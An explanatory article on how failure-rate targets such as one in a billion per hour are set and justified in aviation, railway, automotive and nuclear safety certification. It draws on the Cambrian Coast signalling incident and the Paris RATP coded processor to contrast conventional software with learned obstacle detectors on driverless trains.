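# Failure-rate targets and safety certification: conventional software and learned AI in control of physical machines

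## What does it mean to certify that a machine is safe?

In safety certification, a regulator, or another body with the power to refuse, approves a machine for service because there is good enough evidence that it will seldom hurt anyone. If a computer controls the machine, engineering standards usually set a maximum rate at which the computer may fail dangerously. The methods for showing that a system stays below this limit are older than software. In a public lecture, *Safety-Critical Systems*, the British software engineer Thomas (2017) traces them to chemical plants and oil refineries, where people worked the valves by hand and a typical cause of failure was a corroded pipe. Engineers later applied the methods to programs written by people, though the methods did not fit easily. Manufacturers of trains and cars now want approval for programs produced by training on data.

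### A train with two kinds of software

In a driverless train on an ordinary main line, for example, a conventional computer receives the permitted speed by radio, compares it with the measured speed and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast. A neural network processes images from cameras at the front of the train and has to report any person, animal or object on the track so that the train can sound its horn or brake.

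The speed computer runs deterministic software, which always gives the same output, with the same timing, for the same inputs and internal state. Programmers wrote its rules, and a reviewer can trace an output back to the lines of code that produced it.

The obstacle detector is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody wrote a rule for what a person on the track looks like. A training procedure adjusted the network's numerical weights until its answers matched the labels on a large set of example images. (The two terms are not opposites, since a trained network can be deterministic as well.)

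A metro can run without a driver and without such a detector because its operator can close off the track. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) calls this the crucial difference from main lines, which are open to intrusion and would cost more to fence completely than the fencing is worth. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), from the German driverless regional train project safe.trAIn, says that traditional automation alone cannot take over the driver's lookout on main lines. The detector must also locate the track, because the train should not brake for a person on the platform. One safe.trAIn component, which *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses as its case study, does only this, by sorting the pixels of a camera image into track and everything else.

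Prototypes of complete self-driving trains exist. In AutomatedTrain, a research project that ran until September 2026, a Siemens train drove itself from a siding to a platform at a German test centre, at up to 40 km/h, while an object detection system checked the route. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a second detection system, from Bosch, ran in shadow mode on a Stuttgart commuter train, monitoring real traffic without controlling anything. The signalling was based on the European Train Control System (ETCS), the European standard for sending trains their permitted speed. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* presents the result as proof of technical feasibility, with approval still to come.

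### Tolerable risk

The vocabulary of certification is fairly settled. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether people can get out of the way. A train running too fast towards a level crossing is a hazard even if the crossing is empty, but the risk depends on how many people use the crossing and how much warning they get.

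There is less agreement on how to combine severity and probability. The oldest definition, which *Definitions and Terminology* credits to Abraham de Moivre in 1711, makes risk the expected value of harm, calculated by multiplying the severity of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. By that definition, one death every year and a hundred deaths once a century carry the same risk. Many people would not treat them as the same, and *Definitions and Terminology* acknowledges that averages can mislead where extreme events matter most. Defining risk more loosely, as a "combination" of severity and probability, allows a regulator to be stricter about catastrophes.

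The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that society accepts in a given context. Some risk always remains. The guide discourages "safe" as an adjective because readers take it for a guarantee, and it recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". A certificate is therefore a judgement that the remaining risk is low enough, not a guarantee that an accident cannot happen. Thomas calls whether the risk is low enough a social question rather than a scientific one.

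Legal systems differ in how far they require risk to be reduced. British law requires it to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it unless the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. A company would not have to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but it would have to spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, published by the national safety regulator, HSE, describes an upper region where risk is unacceptable, a lower one where it is broadly acceptable, and a region between them where it is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

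The ISO/IEC guide also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designing the hazard out comes first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to users. For the train, keeping people off the track would remove much of the hazard whether or not any computer worked. The camera network is a protective device, which ranks lower, and relying on it makes the safety of people on the line depend on its giving the right output. Engineers use the term functional safety for the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs.

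### Faults, failures and what causes them

A fault is a defect, such as a cracked relay or a wrong line of code. A failure happens when the system does not do what it should. Many faults never cause a failure, and others can remain in a system for years before they do.

A dangerous failure is a departure from intended behaviour that can lead to harm, rather than one that only stops the machine. If the network misses a person on the track, the failure is dangerous, whereas a false report of an obstacle only makes the train brake and run late. A system can therefore be safe but unreliable. A detector that raised the alarm at every image would never miss anyone, but the train could never run. Standing still is usually safe for a train, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state.

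Failures are either random or systematic, and most of the difficulty with software comes from systematic ones. A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown caused by wear, corrosion or a flipped bit in memory. Nobody can predict when a given relay will stick, but an engineer can run a thousand relays, count the failures and calculate a rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code. Such failures happen with a probability of 1 once certain conditions hold, according to an ISO technical report quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*. Replacing the part with an identical one does not help, because the new part has the same mistake.

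An incident on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales illustrates this in a conventional system, ETCS, that does the same job as the speed computer in the example. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions to give people at level crossings time to see a train coming. The computer that sent instructions to the trains lost these restrictions whenever it restarted. A second computer then had to send them again, and a signaller checked on a screen that they had arrived. Late on 19 October the first computer restarted and the second sent nothing, but the screen still showed the restrictions as in force. The next morning a train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, though nobody was hurt.

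RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) found that a single software thread, one of several small programs running side by side on the second computer, handled both the upload and the information on the screen. When the thread failed, the check failed too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent parts at once. A standby server, the classic remedy for random hardware failure, made no difference.

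The trigger is less certain than the design mistake. RAIB thought a corrupted database was the likely cause, but staff had lost the logs while restoring the service, and the investigators could not rule out electrical interference or a power anomaly. Even if the trigger was physical, a sound design would have shown the signallers that the upload had failed.

Thomas argues convincingly that a systematic failure can have a probability, though some engineers disagree because a given bug either produces a failure in given circumstances or does not. The program may be fixed, but the circumstances in which it runs occur at random, and so do the failures they trigger. A failure probability for software therefore applies to the program together with its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use. If the same program is moved to a different railway, the figure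 may no longer hold. For hardware, engineers had long left systematic failures out of their calculations on the assumption that good practice would eliminate them. Thomas thinks such failures are too common in software to leave out.

The same reasoning distinguishes safety, which concerns accidental harm, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. An attacker looks for the input that causes a failure instead of drawing inputs from the operational profile, so a bug that chance would trigger once in a million years may be exploited within a day. IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's short guide to its general standard IEC 61508, states that the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a system. Thomas (2017) counted the weak treatment of security among the main defects of the standards then in use.

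### Per hour or per demand

Standards express failure limits in two ways. For a function that acts continuously, such as speed enforcement, they limit the failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. For a protective function that acts only occasionally, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, they limit the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed.

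The two cannot be compared until one knows how often demands occur. Suppose the speed computer has one dangerous failure in a million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the obstacle detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, a probability of 10⁻³ on demand. The detector looks a thousand times worse. But to get from the second figure to an hourly one, it has to be multiplied by the rate of demands:

missed obstacles per hour = obstacles per hour × probability of missing one

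On a quiet line with an obstacle every 10,000 hours, this gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times better than the speed computer. On a line where people cross the track every ten hours it gives 10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times worse. The detector is the same in both cases. (The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the chance of a miss is the same on both lines.)

Developers of neural networks tend to use a third unit, the share of images that the network gets wrong, which can't be converted into either of the other two without more information. At ten images a second, an error in one image out of 1,000 means 36 errors an hour. Missing a person in one image may not matter if the network gets the next one right, but missing a person in dark clothing in every image matters a great deal. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* reports that the field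 had no widely accepted measure linking railway safety requirements to the work of AI developers.

### From hazard analysis to operation

Certification follows roughly the same order in most industries: hazard analysis, target, design, evidence, approval, operation. IEC illustrates the first two steps with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis establishes what the protection must do, which in this case is to cut the motor and stop the blade within one second once the cover is 5 mm open. Risk assessment establishes how dependably it must do so, given whether a failure would bruise the operator or sever a hand, and how often anyone lifts the cover. The result is a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades in IEC 61508, each with its own band of failure rates and set of required practices. The train's speed function fits this process easily, but the obstacle detector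 is already awkward at the first step, because "brake for an obstacle" has no measurable threshold like the 5 mm opening.

The manufacturer then designs the system and collects evidence from tests, reviews and analyses of what happens when each part fails. Manufacturers often present this evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An independent assessor, usually a specialist firm, examines the argument. A regulator or, for some equipment, the customer then decides whether to approve the system. On the Cambrian line, Ansaldo STS supplied the system, Lloyd's Register Rail was the independent assessor, and a panel at Network Rail, which owns the track, decided whether to accept the safety case.

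That project went through every step, but RAIB found that none of them caught the shared thread. The designers knew that the second computer had a lower SIL than the task required, and they relied on the signaller's check to compensate. The check could work only if the screen got its data by a separate path, but no written requirement specified this. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain wrote the code, probably without knowing that the separation mattered. The hazard log contained a requirement that the screen always agree with the data in use, but the test for it did not examine what would happen if the software failed.

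The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It filed a comment in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French product on which the Welsh system was based. Ansaldo STS sent a review by the French railway SNCF instead, and the assessor closed the comment. The French design was still changing at the time. Before it entered service, its engineers moved the speed restrictions into memory that survives a restart. This happened to remove the problem in France, but nobody made the same change to the Welsh system.

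Operation is the last step, and it continues to produce evidence. The Cambrian system had been in full service for more than six years when the restrictions disappeared. Three trains crossed the affected stretch that morning, and their drivers reported nothing. The fourth driver told the control centre that the information on the cab display was wrong.

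## What failure rates do safety standards require?

For the most serious failures, most industries aim for between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. A rate of 10⁻⁹ is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running. These similar figures apply to different things in different industries. In aviation the limit applies to an event that would destroy the aircraft, while in cars it applies only to breakdowns of the electronics.

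| Sector | Figure | Unit | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, large aeroplanes | 10⁻⁹ or less | Per flight hour, averaged over the fleet | Each catastrophic failure condition | Mistakes in software and design, crew errors, sabotage |
| General industry (IEC 61508), continuous or frequent use | SIL 1: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵<br>SIL 2: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶<br>SIL 3: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷<br>SIL 4: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Dangerous failures per hour | One safety function | Software faults have no calculated rate; required practices address them |
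| General industry (IEC 61508), demands at most once a year | SIL 1: 10⁻² to 10⁻¹<br>SIL 2: 10⁻³ to 10⁻²<br>SIL 3: 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³<br>SIL 4: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Probability of failure on demand | One safety function | As above |
| Railway signalling (IEC 62425) | The same hourly bands, SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Dangerous failures per hour | One function of an electronic signalling system | Software faults, which come under a separate standard; the driver |
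| Cars (ISO 26262) | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D: below 10⁻⁸<br>ASIL B and C: below 10⁻⁷<br>ASIL A: none | Per hour of operation | Random hardware failures that defeat one safety goal | Software faults; wrong outputs from a sensor that works as designed |
| Nuclear reactors | 10⁻⁴ | Per demand, or per year | The lowest failure probability that a licensee can claim for one software-based system before regulators apply "extreme caution" | Random hardware failures; the risk from the plant as a whole |

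### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits the probability of each failure condition according to its severity. A failure condition is something that happens to the aircraft, such as losing all the cockpit displays in cloud, whatever combination of faults led to it. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its probability must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The limits for less severe conditions are 10⁻⁷ (hazardous), 10⁻⁵ (major) and 10⁻³ (minor).

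Early airworthiness codes told designers what to build and set no failure-rate targets. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes a rule that chain sprockets must have guards so that the chain cannot jam. Rules like this worked while each system on an aircraft was simple and separate. Automatic landing, introduced in the early 1960s, depended on so many connected systems that regulators began to set a level of safety instead and left designers to show that the aircraft met it. British regulators then extended the method to Concorde.

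Daniels (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the official derivation from the 2007 rules of the European regulator, EASA. It starts from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, and new designs should do no worse:

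10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour from all systems together

A limit on the total is awkward to use, because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until someone has analysed every system and added up the results. The authorities therefore gave each catastrophic condition an equal share. To do this they needed to know how many such conditions an aircraft has, and here the European text is candid: "it was assumed, arbitrarily, that there are about one hundred potential Failure Conditions". That gives:

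10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

JAR-25, the joint European code that came before EASA's, gave the same accident figures, but they are less certain than they look. Vincent puts the worldwide accident rate from all causes in the 1970s at roughly four per million hours. A tenth of that is 4 × 10⁻⁷, so on his account the target of 10⁻⁷ required a fourfold improvement, whereas the official text only requires new aircraft to match the existing record. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an accident. Both accounts still arrive at 10⁻⁷, which suggests that the authorities wanted a round number of about that size and that the statistics supported it only loosely.

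Concorde's standard set no numerical limit for catastrophic conditions. According to the FAA, the British authority reasoned that no single failure, however improbable, should be able to cause a catastrophe. The general British requirements that followed introduced the figure of 10⁻⁹, but only for combinations of failures. American guidance adopted it in 1982. With narrow exceptions, a manufacturer still cannot use a very low failure rate to justify a part whose failure alone could bring down the aircraft.

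The limit is also approximate. The FAA asks for a probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ and accepts a calculated value up to three times higher, because data on component failures are rarely precise. It is stricter about failures that are dangerous in only one phase of flight. If a fault is dangerous only during landing, the manufacturer has to meet the limit for each landing and cannot average the risk over the hours of cruising before it.

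### What the number means for a fleet

FAA describes a condition that meets the limit as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. Take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. If each flies about 3,300 hours a year, the fleet flies about 10⁸ hours in total:

1,000 aircraft × 30 years × 3,300 hours × 10⁻⁹ per hour ≈ 0.1

So there is about a 10% chance that the event happens at least once. The result depends on how many hours a year each aircraft flies. Steve Tockey, a software engineer in the exchange that Daniels joined, assumed 5,000 hours, which would raise the chance to about 14%.

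That is the risk from one condition. If an aircraft had a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the same fleet could expect ten catastrophic accidents from its systems. The FAA does not treat this as an acceptable result, and it states that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. Presumably few conditions on a real aircraft are right at their limit. But "one in a billion" is a much weaker guarantee than it seems, because the risk must be multiplied by the number of conditions and the size of the fleet.

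Fleet size also makes it hard to compare industries, because a failure rate that makes an event unlikely ever to happen to one type of aircraft can make it routine for a popular car. Suppose a million cars of one model are each driven for 400 hours a year. Together they run for 4 × 10⁸ hours a year, four times as long as the aircraft fleet flies in three decades. At the limit for ASIL D, the strictest automotive grade, the model could have four dangerous hardware failures a year for each safety goal. Each would put far fewer people at risk than the loss of an airliner, and many would hurt nobody.

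### Safety integrity levels

The hourly and on-demand bands in IEC 61508 differ by a factor of 10,000. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guide for the railway industry, attributes this to the number of hours in a year, roughly 10⁴. If a plant needs a shutdown function once a year and the function fails on one demand in 10,000, it will fail dangerously about once in 10,000 years, or 10⁻⁸ times per hour. SIL 4 therefore starts at 10⁻⁴ failures per demand in the on-demand bands and at 10⁻⁸ failures per hour in the hourly bands.

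Engineers usually apply the on-demand bands only when a safety function is needed no more than once a year. On most open railway lines, people and animals get onto the track more often than that. The obstacle detector on the example train would therefore need an hourly failure-rate target, although it acts only when there is something to detect. If the train met an obstacle every 100 hours, SIL 4 would allow the detector to miss at most one obstacle in a million, and SIL 2 at most one in 10,000.

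When someone on the mailing list asked how the committee had chosen the boundaries, Peter Ladkin, a retired professor at Bielefeld, answered that powers of ten had no theoretical basis and that the figures came from aviation. He thought the committee had probably copied aviation because it had been improving its safety record for half a century before IEC 61508 appeared. If he is right, aviation's arbitrary figure of one hundred may also have had some influence on the limits for chemical plants and railway signals.

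The railway version of the standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), links each SIL to a tolerable failure rate for one function. It covers the signalling system as a whole and its hardware, but refers to a separate standard, IEC 62279, for software. The speed computer on the example train would normally need SIL 4. Its manufacturer would then calculate a failure rate for the computer's electronics and follow a set of practices for its software.

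Abbott Risk Consulting warns that people in the railway industry often misunderstand safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to a function in a particular application, so a supplier who advertises a "SIL 4 product" without naming the function and application has given an incomplete description. The level describes how rigorously people designed and checked the equipment, not how well it performs. A system may therefore turn out to be more or less safe than its level suggests. For example, one built to SIL 2 may be as safe as SIL 4 requires.

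### A limit on claims: nuclear software

The nuclear figure in the table concerns how low a failure rate anyone can credibly claim for a piece of software, whereas the other figures are the highest failure rates an industry will tolerate. It comes from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries. They agree to treat any claim below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system with "extreme caution", whether it is expressed in failures on demand or dangerous failures per year. The position applies only where a plant has numerical reliability targets for its computers, and not every safety demonstration uses such targets.

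The regulators' reason for caution is that nobody can precisely measure the reliability of a computer-based system, estimates usually rest on expert judgement, and current techniques cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Their suggested grading scheme has four levels, from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴. The SIL 4 band for functions on demand runs from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁵, so the regulators would treat almost any claim within it with extreme caution.

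A reactor may need its protection to fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), which designers can try to achieve by adding a second system of a different design. If each system fails on one demand in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 100 million. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software does not accept that figure without justification, because two programs may fail on the same input. The pair's true failure probability could be anywhere from zero to the 10⁻⁴ of one system alone, and there is no precise method of guaranteeing independence. Where a plant needs two different systems, the task force recommends considering a simple one without a computer as the second. It also forbids a licensee to combine four poor systems, each with a failure probability of 10⁻¹, and claim that the result is equal to one good system at 10⁻⁴.

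The 2026 edition extends these positions to machine learning without changing the figure.

### Why the calculations leave software out

In aviation, on railways and in cars, engineers calculate the failure rate from the hardware alone. They look up how often each part breaks down, work out which combinations of breakdowns would be dangerous, and compare the total with the target. The calculation leaves out programming mistakes. The FAA defines a mistake in requirements, design or implementation as an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. The IEC 61508 bands formally apply to a whole safety function, including such mistakes, but engineers calculate a rate only for the hardware.

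The reasons for this are practical. A new program has no failure history to count, and engineers normally correct a mistake once it is found, so any earlier count no longer describes the product. The FAA notes that engineers used to find design errors in simple equipment by testing everything the equipment could do. With complex functions this is impractical or impossible, either because there would be too many tests or because nobody can list all the states the system might enter. In 1998 an advisory group to the FAA raised the concern that methods made for simple, conventional systems might not cover highly integrated ones.

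Regulators therefore accept evidence about the software's development process in place of a failure rate. Aviation regulators call this development assurance, meaning planned work intended to give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The practices must be stricter when a malfunction would have worse consequences. The FAA does not present these practices as proof that the software fails less often than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and relating a level of rigour to an actual failure rate remains a matter of judgement.

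Leaving software out of the sum gives the same total as assuming that it never fails. On the Cambrian line, a calculation of hardware failure rates would have missed the shared software thread. The nuclear regulators seem more honest on this point, since they put a number on software failure and limit how low that number can be. However, the number is mostly expert opinion.

The calculations treat people in much the same way. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis can assume that they will respond correctly. This assumption has been questioned. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law calling for manufacturers to document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

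Abbott Risk Consulting says that a human train driver cannot be assured to meet any SIL. The example train's speed computer takes over a task for which signalling engineers already have a target, but its obstacle detector replaces a driver's lookout, for which no standard ever required a failure rate. A failure-rate target for the detector therefore needs a new basis, such as the measured performance of drivers.

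### Are numerical targets worth having?

The strongest argument for numerical targets is that they let engineers compare designs that no one writing a list of rules could have anticipated. A designer can ask whether a third sensor would reduce the risk more than a better second one, and a regulator can approve an unfamiliar layout without first writing a rule for it. Targets also help engineers decide when a design is safe enough. Abbott Risk Consulting points out that making everything as safe as possible takes time and money and can make a system worse at its job, since each added monitor may shut down equipment that is working properly. The aviation method also has a long record, and the FAA has kept the Concorde-era values because it finds the safety of aircraft designed this way acceptable. But those aircraft also had to meet other rules, including the ban on catastrophic single failures,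 so it is hard to say how much of their safety is due to the 10⁻⁹ target.

Critics object that nobody can know failure rates this precisely. Most very low figures come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose two channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and an accident happens only if both fail within the same hour. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, the rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. An analyst who overlooks these shared causes will report a rate a thousand times too low, and test data from a single channel won't reveal the error.

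An analyst who knows the target can also adjust the inputs until the total falls below it. The many inputs include the failure rate of each part, the chance of bad weather and the time between inspections. Because the aviation limit applies to each condition separately, an analyst could even split one condition into several narrower ones and give each its own allowance of 10⁻⁹.

The FAA restricts some of the assumptions that manufacturers can use to meet a failure-rate target. For conditions that the aircraft is designed to handle, such as landing in very poor visibility, the analysis should usually assume that the condition is present, with a probability of 1. For other weather and flight conditions, manufacturers can use a list of accepted probabilities, but they need statistically valid data or service experience to use different ones. If the calculation depends on inspections that find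 hidden faults, and routine servicing would not cover them, the inspections can become mandatory maintenance for the airline. These rules do little to prevent an honest mistake about whether failures are independent, which is why the FAA calls meeting the number "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

Engineers can most safely use calculated failure rates to compare hardware designs and find weak points. Quoting them as the chance of an accident causes the most harm. The FAA will not accept a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. This rule depends on someone reviewing that experience, but Vincent found no systematic process for checking the assumptions in a safety assessment over the life of an aircraft type. Engineers may revisit these assumptions after an accident or incident.

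## Where does one in 10^12 come from, and what does it cover?

No limit in the table above is lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement a thousand times stricter, for a safety-critical processor on urban trains. It must have fewer than 10⁻¹² failures per hour, a rate of one failure in about 114 million years.

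In *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, a set of lecture slides published by the Paris transport operator RATP, Chartier (2007) gives 10⁻¹² per hour as the "theoretical result" for RATP's coded processor alone, and 10⁻⁹ for the processor together with the transmission of data between train and track. If both figures use the same definition of failure, the data link accounts for 99.9% of the risk. Dolle (2007), an engineer at Siemens, which supplied a similar system for the Canarsie Line in New York, also puts the dangerous failure rate of the whole system at just under 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the operator's and the manufacturer's own figures, the system passengers depend on is therefore at the strict end of the SIL 4 band, with a failure rate about a thousand times higher than the figure for the processor alone.

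RATP first used the coded processor in SACEM, a 1988 train protection system for line A of the RER, the Paris suburban network. The line was saturated in the 1980s, and RATP wanted to run trains closer together than traditional signalling allowed. SACEM needed a computer to control the spacing and speed of trains, much like the speed computer on the example train.

Older signalling used relays built so that a breakdown would normally leave them in the safe position. A microprocessor has no safe position, and one flipped bit can turn a limit of 30 km/h into 94. Chips also fail too often for the strictest target, SIL 4, which allows at most ten dangerous failures per billion hours. *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes* (Schiffel, 2011) cites rates of 50 to 200 failures per billion hours for chips with protective measures and more than 50,000 for chips without them. RATP therefore needed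 a way to detect the processor's errors before they affected the brakes.

### How a coded processor catches its own errors

Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, compares the method to casting out nines, an old classroom check on multiplication. To check that 23 × 14 = 322, a pupil replaces each number with its remainder after division by nine. Both 23 and 14 leave 5. The product of those remainders is 25, which leaves 7, and 322 also leaves 7, so the answer passes. The wrong answer 332 would leave 8 and be caught. A random wrong answer gets through about one time in nine, and some common slips, such as swapping two digits to write 232 instead of 322, always get through.

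The coded processor uses a much larger divisor, the key A, which is 32 or 48 bits long. Each safety-related value has two parts, the number itself and a check part. Dolle gives the formula for the check part:

check part = −(2ᵏ × value mod A) + B + D

The first term is the remainder, with 2ᵏ as a fixed scaling factor. B is a signature, a fixed number that depends on the variable and the operations that produced it. D is a date that changes with every cycle of the program. The program computes on the values and the check parts separately, and a result counts as correct if its value and check part still match.

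A toy example shows why all three terms are needed. Suppose the key is only 97, there is no scaling factor, and the speed computer adds the train's position, 40, to its braking distance, 25, to find where the train would stop. The signatures are 11 and 30, and the date is 5. The check part of the position is −40 + 11 + 5 = −24, which is the same as 73 when counting in steps of 97. The check part of the braking distance is −25 + 30 + 5 = 10.

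The processor adds the values and gets 65. It also adds the check parts, subtracting the date once so that it does not count twice, and gets 73 + 10 − 5 = 78. The value and check part add up to 143, or 46 after subtracting 97. The position and braking distance cancel out in this total, leaving only the signatures and the date, which add up to 11 + 30 + 5 = 46.

| What happens | Value | Check part | Total (should be 46) |
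|---|---|---|---|
| The processor adds correctly | 65 | 78 | 46 |
| A flipped bit changes 65 to 73 | 73 | 78 | 54 |
| The processor adds the braking distance to itself | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| The processor uses the braking distance from the previous cycle, when the date was 4 | 65 | 77 | 45 |

A remainder alone would detect only the flipped bit. Adding 25 to 25 is correct arithmetic on the wrong variable, so the signature is needed to detect it. The date detects a value that the processor failed to update. Chartier also lists jumps to the wrong branch of the program, which two further mechanisms detect.

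Because the total does not depend on where the train is, a software tool can work out the expected signatures from the source code before the train runs, and engineers store them in permanent memory. At the end of each cycle, a separate checking device compares them with the signatures the processor produced. The device does not calculate speeds or distances, so it can be simple enough to build from fail-safe circuits. In RATP's design, it controls the power supply to the outputs. If the signatures don't match, the device forces all outputs into their restrictive state, so a hardware error only stops the train.

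The method also catches mistakes by the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The signature tool reads the source code independently, so a faulty translation produces signatures that differ from the expected ones. Siemens could therefore use an ordinary commercial compiler. This works only if the compiler and the signature tool do not share a fault. Dolle justifies this assumption by saying that different people developed them. Schiffel adds that the checking device and the clock that supplies the date must also work correctly, since a faulty checker could let a wrong output through.

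Rutherford's *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* describes a similar American design, a system from General Railway Signal that controls points and signals. A single processor handles each piece of data in two different encodings and must produce a complete set of check words every 50 milliseconds. If it does not, a relay opens and cuts the power to the outputs. Rutherford bases the final assurance of safety on this relay, a device that railway engineers already trusted.

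### From the size of the key to a failure rate

A corrupted value gets past the checker only if it happens to fit its check part. If every wrong value is equally likely, the chance of this is about 1/A. As an illustration, take a key near 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The chance that a random corruption passes is then about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the processor suffers one corruption every 1,000 hours, the rate of undetected errors is:

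10⁻³ per hour × 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ per hour

This is below 10⁻¹², even though the assumed corruption rate is 20 times the rate Schiffel cites for unprotected chips. Some pessimism is reasonable because trains are electrically noisy. Siemens used a key of around 10¹⁴, for which Dolle puts the chance of a false pass at about 10⁻¹⁴ per comparison. With that key, the processor could have 100 random corruptions an hour and still meet 10⁻¹². Dolle therefore says that safety depends only on the size of the code, not on the reliability of the hardware.

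Chartier does not show how RATP derived its 10⁻¹², but a calculation of this kind would explain how an engineer can reach such a number without observing a system for 10¹² hours. Only the corruption rate has to come from experience. The engineer can calculate the rest by assuming that all wrong values are equally likely.

For real hardware, that assumption is doubtful. Memory errors usually flip one bit or a few bits, not a random selection of them, and some keys are bad at catching particular patterns. Schiffel compared several keys of about 31 bits and found that the prime 2³¹ − 1 did far worse than the others, because two flipped bits 31 places apart, changing in opposite directions, alter a number by an exact multiple of this key. In a 64-bit word, about 0.8% of all two-bit errors are of this type and pass undetected, whereas the formula predicts that only one error in two billion will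 pass. Some non-prime keys did much better than the primes, which surprised Schiffel, who had recommended large primes on theoretical grounds.

These tests used Schiffel's own variants of the code and not the Paris key, so they do not show that the Paris figure is wrong. The large Siemens key also provides a wide safety margin. Even if false passes were 10,000 times more likely than Dolle says, one corruption every 1,000 hours would give only 10⁻¹³ undetected errors per hour. But a badly chosen key could eliminate that margin, and Schiffel found no published measurements of how many errors the coded processor detects. According to *Experiences with Software-based Soft-Error Mitigation Using AN-Codes*, it is extremely difficult to predict from coding theory how often errors will go undetected on a particular machine.

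*25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in SACEM in 26 years of operation. But even a hundred computers running continuously for that long would accumulate only about 23 million hours, far too few to distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻⁹. Chartier is therefore right to call the 10⁻¹² figure a "theoretical result".

### Correct execution of a wrong program

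The figure covers errors in executing the program, not mistakes in the program itself. If a programmer enters a limit of 130 km/h where the line allows 30, the processor handles the 130 correctly, the signature tool reads the same faulty source code, and the checker finds a match. Rutherford states that the American system, too, is safe only if the logical rules that the signalling engineers wrote are safe.

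Mistakes like this did occur in Paris. After RATP had finished validating SACEM, tests on the line revealed unsafe behaviour that earlier testing had missed. RATP then had experts check the software mathematically, which Dolle says was very expensive and found about twenty design errors. RATP later used the coded processor on Météor, the driverless line 14, which opened in 1998. In *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, Boulanger counts 110 anomalies that RATP's validation found in the safety software and 400 safety remarks on its specifications. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

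A coded processor could have run any of those faulty programs without a mismatch. From the start, RATP used the coded processor against hardware errors and formal proof against software faults. Chartier gives a failure rate only for the hardware.

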